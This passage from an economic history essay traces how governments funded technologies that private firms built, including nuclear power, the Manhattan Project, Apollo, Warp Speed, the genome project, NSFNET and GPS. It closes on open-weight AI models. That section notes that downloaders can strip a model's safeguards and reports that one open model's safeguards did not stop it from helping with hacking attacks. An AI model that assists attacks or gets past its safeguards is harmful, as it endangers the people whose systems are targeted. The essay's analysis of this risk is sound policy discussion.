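Insurance was the next obstacle. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other industry could get, but the damage from a serious accident could far exceed that. General Electric said it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless Congress acted. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited how much a plant's owner could owe for an accident. Walker and Wellock write that Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather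 arbitrarily because he did not want to give the industry a "blank check". Congress could vote more money after an accident but was not required to.

The limit weakened one of the main financial reasons for a company to be careful. If an accident had caused $5 billion of damage, the guaranteed cover of $560 million would have paid for about 11% of it. Without the law, victims could have sued the owner for the rest, at least until the owner went bankrupt. The owner could still lose the reactor's income, the incentive that Hausman describes, but the law moved much of the cost of a disaster from the company to taxpayers and victims. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021) explains that the same law gave the commission's contractors the protection that DuPont had negotiated in the war.

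The industry has since taken over most of the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), each site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large power reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, which gives each owner a reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts total coverage at more than $16 billion.

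Companies could own reactors from 1954, but the government still owned the fuel inside them. Congress changed this in 1964, when it repealed a finding that government ownership of the material was essential to national security. By then the government thought it could control the material without owning it, and companies still needed a licence to hold it.

Manufacturers contributed a good deal to the boom that followed by selling plants at a loss. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts. Annual orders rose from four reactors in 1965 to 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the commission's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, but its regulatory staff grew by only 50%.

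### The sale of the enrichment business

Uranium enrichment stayed in state hands the longest. In 1993 the government transferred the business to a state-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), and in 1998 it sold the company to investors for about $1.9 billion. The government kept two old plants, in Ohio and Kentucky, and leased them to USEC.

USEC's pursuit of profit also conflicted with its role as the American agent for a deal with Russia to turn uranium from dismantled warheads into reactor fuel. Each shipment made the world a little safer but competed with the fuel that USEC produced itself. Joseph Stiglitz, who had been President Clinton's chief economic adviser, opposed USEC's privatisation partly for this reason. The purchases nevertheless continued until 2013, when the last of 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium had been converted.

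USEC did badly as a business. Its plants used the gaseous diffusion process from the Manhattan Project, which needs far more electricity than the centrifuges its European rivals used. Demand for fuel also fell after the Fukushima accident of 2011. USEC could not raise enough money to build its own centrifuges. It stopped enriching uranium in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. That left the country with one commercial enrichment plant, in New Mexico, owned by Urenco, a European company that belongs partly to the British and Dutch governments.

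State ownership would not have made the old plants cheaper to run. But a government that wanted its own supply of enriched uranium could have paid for new ones on security grounds, whereas USEC had to convince lenders that it could repay them. USEC came out of bankruptcy as Centrus, which later began enriching small amounts of uranium in Ohio under a government contract.

### A race with one runner

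During the war, fear of a German bomb motivated the American project as profit motivates a company, but Germany was not close to building one. German chemists had split the uranium atom in 1938, and Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt the next year warning that this could lead to a bomb. In June 1942, before Groves had met with DuPont, Germany's leaders decided against a full-scale project. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

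Critics argue that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons into the world perhaps as much as a decade early. Its spending peaked at about 0.4% of national income, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. Without the project, Soviet scientists would have had no American design to copy. Einstein later called signing the letter to Roosevelt a great mistake.

This argument is weaker for 1942 than for 1945. In 1942 the Americans had good reason to fear German physicists and little information about what they were doing. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The war with Japan had given the project another purpose, and it spent $48 million in April 1945 and $69 million in May, the month Germany surrendered, according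 to figures Stan Norris posted beneath Wellerstein's article.

We can only guess how much sooner the bomb arrived because of the Manhattan Project, since another government might have started its own. It is easier to establish that the project didn't stop when it lost its original purpose. A company whose market disappears eventually runs out of money, but the Manhattan Project could continue because it had a secret budget and the President's support.

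### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 Act made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Within two years, the conflict between promoting nuclear power and protecting the public was obvious. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a *fast breeder reactor*, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The commission's expert advisers reported that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

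The commission approved construction in August by three votes to one. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue one before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The company had to answer the safety questions before it could start the reactor. The commission refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

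Strauss and Vance had no shares to sell, but they wanted the programme to succeed, and Congress was pressing them to deliver reactors quickly. They were in a similar position to the state agency in the earlier release example.

The commission also tried to keep a set of troubling safety tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that supervised it. In late 1970 and early 1971, its researchers tested an emergency cooling system on a model of a reactor core. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break that had caused the leak, without reaching the core. The model was only nine inches long and differed from a real reactor in other ways, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. The commission had earlier moved money from this kind of safety research to breeder reactors.

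Walker and Wellock conclude that the commission considered building reactors more urgent than settling doubts about their safety. They do not accuse it of ignoring safety. It tightened its radiation limits when scientific bodies recommended this, and it admitted that accidents could happen. Both men were historians at the agency that took over the commission's regulatory work, so they had no obvious reason to flatter it.

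Congress had considered separating the two jobs after the Detroit dispute, but its staff advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit experts. The separation came 17 years later. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the commission's work passed to two new agencies in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission became responsible for the safety of commercial reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over research and weapons production.

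### The weapons plants

The division of 1974 changed little at the weapons plants. The agency that needed the plutonium still supervised the safety of the plants that made it, and secrecy kept most outsiders away. Hanford produced plutonium until 1987 and left behind more than 50 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked. In 1949 its operators deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air, in an experiment related to detecting Soviet plutonium plants, without warning the people living nearby. At Oak Ridge, a plant that made materials for hydrogen bombs lost or could not account for more than two million pounds of mercury, which the public learned only in 1983.

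The government now expects the clean-up of its nuclear sites to take decades and cost around half a trillion dollars. Some of the damage was done before anyone knew how to dispose of such waste safely, and private factories of the same period also polluted their surroundings. The weapons plants were unusual because the government could classify the evidence of their pollution and, for many years, claim that ordinary environmental law did not apply to them.

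Private contractors ran these plants, so the government was not solely to blame. But it set the production targets, paid the bills and protected the contractors from most lawsuits. In 1989 FBI agents looking for evidence of environmental crimes raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads. Its operator, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million. Later that year Congress gave the states clear power to fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous-waste law.

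## How have governments directed a technology while private firms built it?

DuPont's one-dollar fee was unusual. Most companies that work for a government expect a profit, and the government accepts this because it needs their factories and staff. In most state-directed programmes, the government changes what is profitable. For example, no company would have sent people to the Moon in 1969 without a government to pay for it.

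### Who pays for failure?

The contract determines who loses money when a project goes wrong. Under a *cost-plus* contract like DuPont's, the government does. Under a *fixed-price* contract, the government pays an agreed sum for a specified product. In an *advance purchase*, it promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, provided the product passes a test.

| Contract | If costs double | If the product never works | What the firm gains by cutting costs |
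|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus | The government pays the extra | The government loses its money | Nothing, if the fee is fixed |
| Fixed-price | The firm pays the extra | The firm loses what it has spent | The whole saving |
| Advance purchase | The firm pays the extra | The firm loses what it has spent, apart from any public grants | The whole saving, if the product still passes |

Suppose each attempt to develop a vaccine costs $500 million and has a one in four chance of success. A government using cost-plus contracts would have to fund four attempts on average to get one vaccine, which would cost $2 billion plus fees. With an advance purchase, it would pay nothing for the failures, but no company would try unless a success brought in at least $2 billion more than the doses cost to make. The government would pay about the same on average, but the company would need $500 million that it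 could afford to lose, which rules out most small firms.

Fixed prices suit products that firms already know how to make. General Electric lost money on its fixed-price reactor at Oyster Creek, and a company that must set a price for something entirely new will either refuse or set it very high. A fixed price also gives a firm a reason to skimp on quality, as the private owner does in Hart and colleagues' prison model. Under a cost-plus contract, the government needs staff who can judge whether the firm's spending was necessary.

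### How the wartime research office bought inventions

The United States learned to buy research on a large scale during the Second World War. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of scientists to develop weapons. A year later Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran the country's atomic research until the army took over. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the office spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts. It had only 850 full-time paid employees at its peak, because universities and companies did most of the research.

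The government had paid for very little outside research before the war, except in agriculture, so the office had to invent a suitable contract. Each contract specified a problem and a date for the final report but let the researchers choose their methods. Officials could review a project within a week, and work usually started long before anyone signed the full contract. Many contracts lasted about six months, with an understanding that the office would extend them if the work went well. For the most uncertain problems, the office paid several teams to try competing approaches.

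Companies did this work at cost, so patents were an important part of their reward. The office at first reserved the right to decide who would own any invention, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several companies refused to sign because they were lending their best staff to work on problems close to their own business, and the government might license the results to a competitor. After long negotiations, the office adopted a new "long form" clause that let a company patent what it invented and gave the government a free licence for military use. The office had also wanted a licence for all other government uses but did not get one.

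The office kept its original "short form" clause for medical research, where scientists generally disapproved of patents, and for the large university laboratories it equipped. It moved atomic research to the short form once a bomb looked possible. The government therefore kept ownership where it had paid for most of the equipment or where security was a concern, and gave it up where it needed knowledge companies already had.

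Radar came under the short form. British scientists brought the cavity magnetron, a device that produces powerful microwaves, to America in the autumn of 1940. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used the magnetron to develop new radar systems, and employed more than 4,000 people at its peak.

British researchers also brought penicillin, which they could make only in tiny amounts. The office supported attempts to synthesise the drug chemically, but these failed. A government laboratory in Illinois and several drug companies learned to grow the mould in large tanks, and American output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. The office sometimes relaxed its patent rules for medicine to get capable companies to take part.

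Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia objected that public money was creating private property, and that most of it went to big companies and a few universities. Ten states received about 90% of the spending. Bush's officials had expected this criticism, but they chose contractors who could deliver good work quickly.

### Did the effect last?

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, tested whether wartime research changed where Americans invented things after the war. They matched the office's records of 2,254 contracts with American patents from 1930 to 1970. They then divided the patents into *clusters*, each consisting of one technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. A cluster's "OSRD rate" was the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from research the office had funded. Their main equation was:

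ln(patents_ict) = Σ_t β_t · ln(OSRD rate_ic) · year_t + α_ic + δ_t + ε_ict

*i* is the county, *c* the technology and *t* the year. *α* removes permanent differences between clusters, *δ* removes changes that affected the whole country in a given year, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. Each *β* measures how strongly a cluster's patents in that year were related to its wartime rate, compared with 1930. If *β* were 0.26, for example, a cluster with twice the rate would have about 20% more patents, since 2^0.26 is about 1.2.

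Before 1940, patenting grew at much the same pace in clusters where the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) would later fund a high share of wartime patents and in those where it would fund a low share. After the war, it grew faster in the high-share clusters. Doubling the OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By 1970, the clusters with the most wartime funding produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than those with none. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell when it ended, and by 1965 were at more than ten times their pre-war level. Both private and government-funded patents grew, and new firms moved in or started up nearby.

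The office did not choose places at random, so some of these clusters might have grown anyway. They had grown much like other clusters before 1940, which makes this less likely. Gross and Sampat also argue that the office picked projects for their military value, not their commercial promise. It is harder to tell how much the growth added to the country's inventions, since an engineer who moved to Boston from another American city would widen the gap between clusters without adding to the national total. American patenting in the same technologies rose relative to foreign patenting, which suggests a national gain, though the war's far greater damage in Europe may explain some of the difference.

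The main estimates support Bush's claim that public research could have large benefits. They cannot settle his dispute with Kilgore over who should own the results, because they do not separate contracts that gave patents to companies from those that kept them for the government.

### Apollo

President Kennedy chose the Moon because he wanted to beat the Soviet Union at something. In April 1961 he asked his advisers for a space programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win", and the next month he called for a Moon landing by the end of the decade. The budget of NASA, the American space agency, rose from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. The 1965 figure was 5.3% of the federal budget. CBS News' *Apollo 11* puts the share at about 4.4% in 1966, when spending on Apollo peaked.

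Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Apollo and related projects accounted for about three-fifths of NASA's spending over those years. At that rate, they would have taken about $3 billion of the agency's 1965 budget.

Between 80% and 90% of NASA's budget in the 1960s went to contractors, who had roughly ten times as many people working on its projects as NASA did. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* explains that NASA's own engineers planned the programme, ran competitions for contracts and checked the work. With a few exceptions, they did not build the spacecraft. Some of them resented this, and also objected that an engineer who has never built a rocket cannot easily judge a contractor's design.

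NASA therefore kept some of the practical work for itself. Wernher von Braun, who had developed rockets for Nazi Germany and then for the US Army, kept strong laboratories and workshops at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama under what he called the "dirty hands" philosophy (American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn*). The government struggled to keep people with these skills. In 1962 officials warned Kennedy that its research laboratories were losing scarce talent to the government's own contractors.

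Nobody knew what a Moon landing would cost, so NASA mostly used cost-plus contracts. Gemini, the programme that tested techniques for Apollo, cost over 40% more than early estimates. NASA's administrator, James Webb, asked Kennedy for extra money, but Kennedy refused and Congress cut the agency's funding by 3% (NASA, 2013). NASA later revised its main spacecraft contracts so that the contractor's fee depended partly on cost, punctuality and performance.

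NASA's engineers could find faults but did not always get them fixed. In late 1965 a NASA review criticised North American Aviation, which was building the Apollo command module, for delays, overspending and poor workmanship. In January 1967 a fire in the module killed three astronauts during a ground test. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA had approved the design, so it shared the blame with the contractor, and both had been working to Kennedy's deadline.

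Apollo's money began to run out before anyone reached the Moon. The Vietnam War and new social programmes were becoming expensive, and in 1965 President Johnson's economic advisers persuaded him to contain the space budget, according to NASA's history of its Apollo engineers. Few people outside the agency wanted an equally ambitious successor. After six landings, NASA stated in its 1973 budget proposal that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no more money for it.

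The Manhattan Project continued after its original purpose was gone because the government found other uses for the bomb. By contrast, the Saturn V, the rocket that launched the Moon missions, was too expensive for other missions, and no private customer wanted one. Artemis, NASA's current programme to return to the Moon, has received much less funding than Apollo did. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts its projected cost up to the first landing at about $105 billion, compared with $290 billion for Apollo.

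### Operation Warp Speed

In the spring of 2020 the US government set up Operation Warp Speed, run jointly by the health and defence departments, to get COVID-19 vaccines developed, manufactured and distributed as fast as possible. It backed six vaccines, from AstraZeneca, Janssen, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. Officials deliberately chose vaccines that worked in different ways, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. This reduced the risk that a single flaw would ruin them all. If each vaccine had a one in four chance of success and their results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 82%.

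The government used several kinds of contract. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech took no American money for development, but in July 2020 they agreed to sell the United States 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Moderna, a much smaller company that had never brought a product to market, received nearly $1 billion towards development as well as orders for doses. The government also paid for large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished, so taxpayers would bear much of the loss if a vaccine failed. Federal law protected the manufacturers from most lawsuits over side effects, much as the Price-Anderson Act had limited reactor owners' liability.

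Vaccines usually take years to develop, but regulators authorised Pfizer's on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, about seven months after the programme began. By September 2021 the government had acquired more than 673 million doses, enough for 373 million people, more than the country's population. It had committed at least $29.8 billion by then, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022).

The American government had ordered 1.7 billion doses by October 2021, including 500 million from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines were still not authorised in the United States in January 2022. These orders were insurance, so the success of other vaccines did not make them a waste. It is unclear how much time the programme saved, because the vaccines built on decades of public research and the first to be authorised, Pfizer's, had relied least on the American government.

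Warp Speed supervised its contractors with far fewer people than Apollo had. The military office that handled many of the contracts lent it 10 to 12 employees at first, and could not add about 75 more until May 2021, when the vaccines were already in use. GAO also found serious gaps in the programme's master schedule. The start of one late-stage trial could have slipped by 667 days before the schedule showed any delay to the vaccine. Officials replied that they had never meant to complete the schedule, given how fast they had to work.

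These weaknesses probably did less harm than they would have at NASA. Drug companies already knew how to run large trials, and the Food and Drug Administration, the country's medicines regulator, judged the results. The government could wait for evidence from tens of thousands of volunteers, whereas NASA had to judge a spacecraft before anyone flew in it.

### Who benefited from the vaccines?

The speed of the vaccine contracts made it harder for the public to see what the government had agreed to. Five of the six companies signed "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 did not automatically apply to these agreements. The Act lets contractors keep patents on inventions made with federal money, but it also lets the government use those inventions and sometimes make the owner license them to others. Officials could negotiate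 different patent terms with each company. GAO says this flexibility can attract firms that would otherwise avoid government work, but it also found that agencies had recorded some of the spending inaccurately and had not publicly named all the recipients.

Ownership of Moderna's vaccine was disputed because government scientists had worked on it with the company. The National Institutes of Health said three of its researchers had helped invent the vaccine's key genetic sequence, but Moderna disagreed. The company later paid $400 million to license a separate government technique that it had used in the vaccine.

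Covid-19 vaccine prices rose once the US government stopped buying for everyone. Pfizer charged the government $19.50 a dose in its first contract, but in 2023 both Pfizer and Moderna set American list prices of more than $100 a dose. Critics said that taxpayers were paying twice for research they had helped to fund. Pfizer, which had paid for its own development, cited the higher cost of supplying smaller orders to many separate buyers.

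Poorer countries had to wait for vaccines. The 1.7 billion doses were for use in the United States, which had donated 122.7 million of them by the end of September 2021 and promised to buy a billion more Pfizer doses for other countries. In October 2020 India and South Africa had asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. Drug companies replied that supply was limited more by shortages of factories, ingredients and expertise than by intellectual property rights, and that weaker patents would discourage research before the next pandemic. In June 2022, after the worst shortages had ended, the organisation's members agreed to a narrower measure covering only vaccine patents.

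The companies were partly right about expertise. Moderna had promised in 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach other manufacturers how to make the vaccine. Afrigen, a South African company working with the World Health Organization, had to produce its own version from public information. This also supports requiring companies that accept public money to share their methods as well as their patents.

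### What stayed commercial

In Apollo, Warp Speed and the work of the wartime research office, the government set the goal independently of commercial incentives but left most production to private firms. Governments can choose badly, and the United States also paid Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner that never flew. Ownership of the results varied more across programmes. By law, NASA owned its contractors' inventions unless it waived the right, while Pfizer and Moderna kept control of their vaccines. A company that owns the design can go back to choosing customers and prices for profit once the government has its product.

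A government would have to bargain over ownership before it signs the contract, often when it most needs the company's help. The wartime office gave up patents because firms with valuable knowledge refused to work without them. It had a stronger position at MIT, where it was paying for a new laboratory. A government with its own engineers and equipment can bargain harder because it doesn't have to accept the company's terms.

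Apollo and Warp Speed have become models for proposed AI programmes. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project because it was public and run by civilians. They want a federal programme to fund safety research and useful civilian applications, and think it would be less likely to provoke a military race with China. However, Kennedy chose the Moon because he wanted to beat the Soviet Union in space, which makes Apollo an odd model for avoiding a race. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, instead proposes government benchmarks, coordinated compute and funding for a few ambitious projects. He wants a system that could fit ten years of progress in AI research into one. Neither proposal specifies who would own the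 resulting systems.

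## Can the results of a technology programme be kept open to everyone?

A government that has paid for an invention can avoid arguing over who owns it by letting everyone use it. Nobody can then charge for exclusive access, but companies can still profit from what they add. A drug company, for example, can use a free map of human genes to develop a medicine and then patent the medicine. The map itself earns nothing, so taxpayers or donors have to pay for it. In 1993, CERN similarly put the basic software of the World Wide Web into the public domain.

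### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA by 2005. Biologists did not usually share new data. David Haussler, whose university put the first draft of the genome online, recalls in *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute) that successful researchers held on to their data for as long as they could. US policy gave the project's laboratories six months to release their data.

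In February 1996 the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new DNA sequences on a public website within 24 hours. The Scientist's *Revisiting Bermuda* describes a later version of the rule, which covered assembled stretches of more than 2,000 letters and allowed a week for raw data. Laboratories that broke the rule could expect this to count against their next grant application. The idea of daily sharing came from John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had worked on the DNA of a small worm. It had helped worm researchers coordinate their work and catch errors. It was also likely to make human genes harder to patent.

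In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the genome within three years. The public project brought its own deadline forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft before then. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project finished in April 2003. The Bermuda rule had helped Celera compete, since the company could download the public data and used them in its own draft.

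*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) describes how Celera sold data that would soon be free. Anyone could look at its draft, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but they had to agree not to pass it on. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. A company that wanted to sell a product based on the data also had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but according to Venter, they didn't want to wait.

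### What did Celera's restrictions cost?

Celera's terms restricted the use of some genes for up to two years, while others were free to all. Williams used this difference to test whether the restrictions held back later research. Only Celera had sequenced 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes when it published its draft. She compared these genes with 2,851 others that became public in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes from 2001 | Gap after adjusting for earlier research |
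|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 0.33 fewer |
| At least a tentative link to a disease or other trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | 15.8 points lower |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 1.7 points lower |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 1.4 points lower |

The unadjusted gaps are too large because the public project deliberately started with genes of known medical value, such as the one that causes Huntington's disease, and Celera's genes were less promising on average. The last column therefore adjusts for how many papers scientists had published about each gene between 1970 and 2000.

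Some genes might still have been more promising in ways that earlier papers did not show, so Williams also followed each gene over time:

papers_gy = α + δ_g + γ_y + β · celera_gy + ε_gy

Here *g* is the gene and *y* the year. The variable *celera* is 1 while only Celera has sequenced the gene and 0 once the sequence is public. The other terms work as in Gross and Sampat's equation for wartime patents, with *δ* for permanent differences between genes and *γ* for changes from year to year. The estimate of *β* was −0.11, so a gene under Celera's terms attracted 0.11 fewer papers a year, compared with an average of only 0.24 for all genes.

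Williams's last comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on the genes did not predict which were released first. The two groups were soon attracting similar numbers of papers, but several years later scientists still knew less about the genes released in 2003. Williams could not rule out that the extra year of restriction had left research on those genes permanently a year behind.

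She estimates the overall loss of research and products at 20% to 30%. As an illustration, she calculates that Celera's genes would have had about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests if they had matched the other genes. That calculation uses the unadjusted gaps, and the adjusted gaps imply about 550 more papers and 24 more tests.

Two problems made it harder for Celera to license its data to companies with profitable ideas, even though in theory both sides would gain. A company had to describe its idea to Celera, which might then develop a rival product. Most companies also seem to have negotiated only after spending money on research, when they were in a weak position to refuse Celera's price. Academics hesitated too, and one scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

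We cannot tell from the study whether the world would have been better off without Celera. Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, in which case total research fell by less than the estimates imply. Many observers also thought competition from Celera sped up the public project. If so, getting the whole genome sooner may have been worth two years of restrictions on 6% of genes. Williams suggests that a public body could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its data immediately. This would have kept the reward for sequencing without the restrictions, though the two sides would have had to agree on a price.

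### A research network closed to business

NSFNET, the network that became the backbone of the American internet, was at first free for researchers and closed to ordinary commerce. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research, opened it in 1986 to connect five supercomputing centres. It soon connected regional networks and, through them, more than 200 colleges and universities. Its acceptable use policy allowed only traffic that supported research and education, so Lexis, a legal database company, could use the network to serve law students but not Apple's lawyers.

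Kesan and Shah describe in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* how the NSF relaxed this rule in stages. In 1988 it let the telephone company MCI connect its commercial email service as an experiment. It loosened the wording of the policy in 1990, and in late 1992 it began to accept business traffic that benefited research only indirectly. In *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, Curran (2015) recalls the relief at his network when, after the first change of wording, it stopped asking new customers to state a research purpose.

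The ban had also encouraged companies to build their own networks, as NSF officials had expected. This was easy for the companies because NSFNET used TCP/IP, a set of rules for exchanging data that no company owned. Several commercial networks connected to each other and reached one another's customers without using NSFNET.

The NSF's Stephen Wolff distinguished between letting businesses use a public network and handing the network to them, according to the report of a 1990 workshop published by the RFC Editor. The NSF was already getting into trouble over this distinction. IBM, MCI and Merit, a university network in Michigan, ran the NSF's network, NSFNET, under contract. In September 1990 they set up a non-profit company, ANS, to take over the work, and the NSF agreed that ANS could look for commercial customers. Nobody told the public about this agreement for about a year. ANS then sold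 access through a profit-making subsidiary, using the same cables as the researchers, a right its competitors did not have. The NSF's inspector general later found almost no record of why the agency had agreed.

After complaints and a congressional hearing, the NSF redesigned the system so that several private backbones would compete and exchange traffic at public meeting points. It shut down NSFNET on 30 April 1995. Private companies then paid for the expansion, and businesses no longer had to justify their traffic. By late 1999, more than 100 million Americans were online, and thousands of companies sold internet access.

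Control of the main cables, or backbone, became much more concentrated. By 2000 five companies carried 80% of backbone traffic: MCI WorldCom, Genuity, AT&T, Sprint, and Cable & Wireless. A small network needs to connect to the large ones so that its customers can reach everyone else's. The NSF had been warned about this, but it neither required the large networks to connect on fair terms nor set minimum standards for the public meeting points. Sprint's own backbone ran at 2.5 billion bits per second, while the meeting point it managed offered at most 45 million. The large companies connected to each other privately and left smaller networks to use the congested public points.

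Kesan and Shah support privatisation but criticise how the government carried it out. They would have required the large networks to connect with smaller ones, as regulators already required telephone companies to do. Open technical rules let anyone build a network but did not oblige an established company to carry a newcomer's traffic.

### Why free GPS stayed a military system

GPS satellites broadcast signals that a receiver uses to calculate its position. Until 2000 the US military, which runs the system, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate to stop enemies from using the system's full accuracy. This practice, called *Selective Availability*, made a receiver's calculated position wander unpredictably by up to about 100 metres, and occasionally more, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000).

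The government was already undermining this protection itself, because the US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that reduced errors to between one and three metres. Civilian demand was also growing. A White House fact sheet, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), reported more than four million users and forecast that the market for GPS applications would double from $8 billion within three years.

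President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000. *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) said that civilian positions would become up to ten times more accurate and that the service would remain free worldwide. The Secretary of Defense had recommended the change. The military could now block GPS in one region during a conflict, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal everywhere. According to the government's account in *Selective Availability*, the government decided in 2007 to buy new satellites that could not degrade the signal, which made the change permanent.

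Civilians can use GPS for free, but they do not control the satellites. The *Memorandum on Space Policy Directive 7* (2021) promises continuous service without user fees, but it also orders the government to improve its ability to deny GPS to enemies. The Secretary of Defense is mainly responsible for funding the system, and new civilian features must not unduly weaken its military functions. The European Union built its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on one that the American military controlled.

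### AI models that anyone can download

Openness is harder to defend when the technology is dangerous, because open results are also available to people who want to cause harm. The American military could offer the GPS signal to everyone and still block it on a battlefield. Nobody can block access in this way to an *open-weight* AI model. Anyone who downloads its weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model on their own computers, alter it and remove its safeguards. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights private, so it can refuse requests and shut down accounts.

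How much danger this adds depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Researchers usually express the gap as the number of months since closed models reached the same level. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. On Epoch's broader index of AI capabilities, a May estimate put the average gap since January at four months, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. These measures differ too much to show whether open models are still catching up.

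Public tests may understate the gap by almost half, according to *How far behind are open models?*, which compares them with private tests that developers cannot prepare for. A measured gap of four months would then be closer to eight. The private results are also imperfect, because some testers run open models through outside companies that may not get the best performance from them.

A joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, supports both sides of the argument over openness. In tests that included 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but better than GLM-5.2, an earlier open model. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide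 margin*.

If open models lag closed ones by a few months, the gap helps only if defenders use it. Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into a common type of hospital software in January, and an open model does in July. Hospitals that update their software by June are safe from the open model. Those that take a year are exposed for six months to anyone who has downloaded the model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare, and adds that open models are much cheaper to run.

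Supporters of open models reply that defenders can download them too. A hospital could adapt a model to its own systems and search its software for weaknesses without sending confidential code to another company. Open models also give customers an alternative when a closed developer raises its prices. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks, including coding, that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

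However, these models come from companies, which can give away weights to attract customers for their paid services. Open weights make it harder for anyone to charge for exclusive access, but the developer still has commercial incentives. Developers also often keep their training data private, so others can use and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Switzerland's publicly funded model Apertus is an exception.

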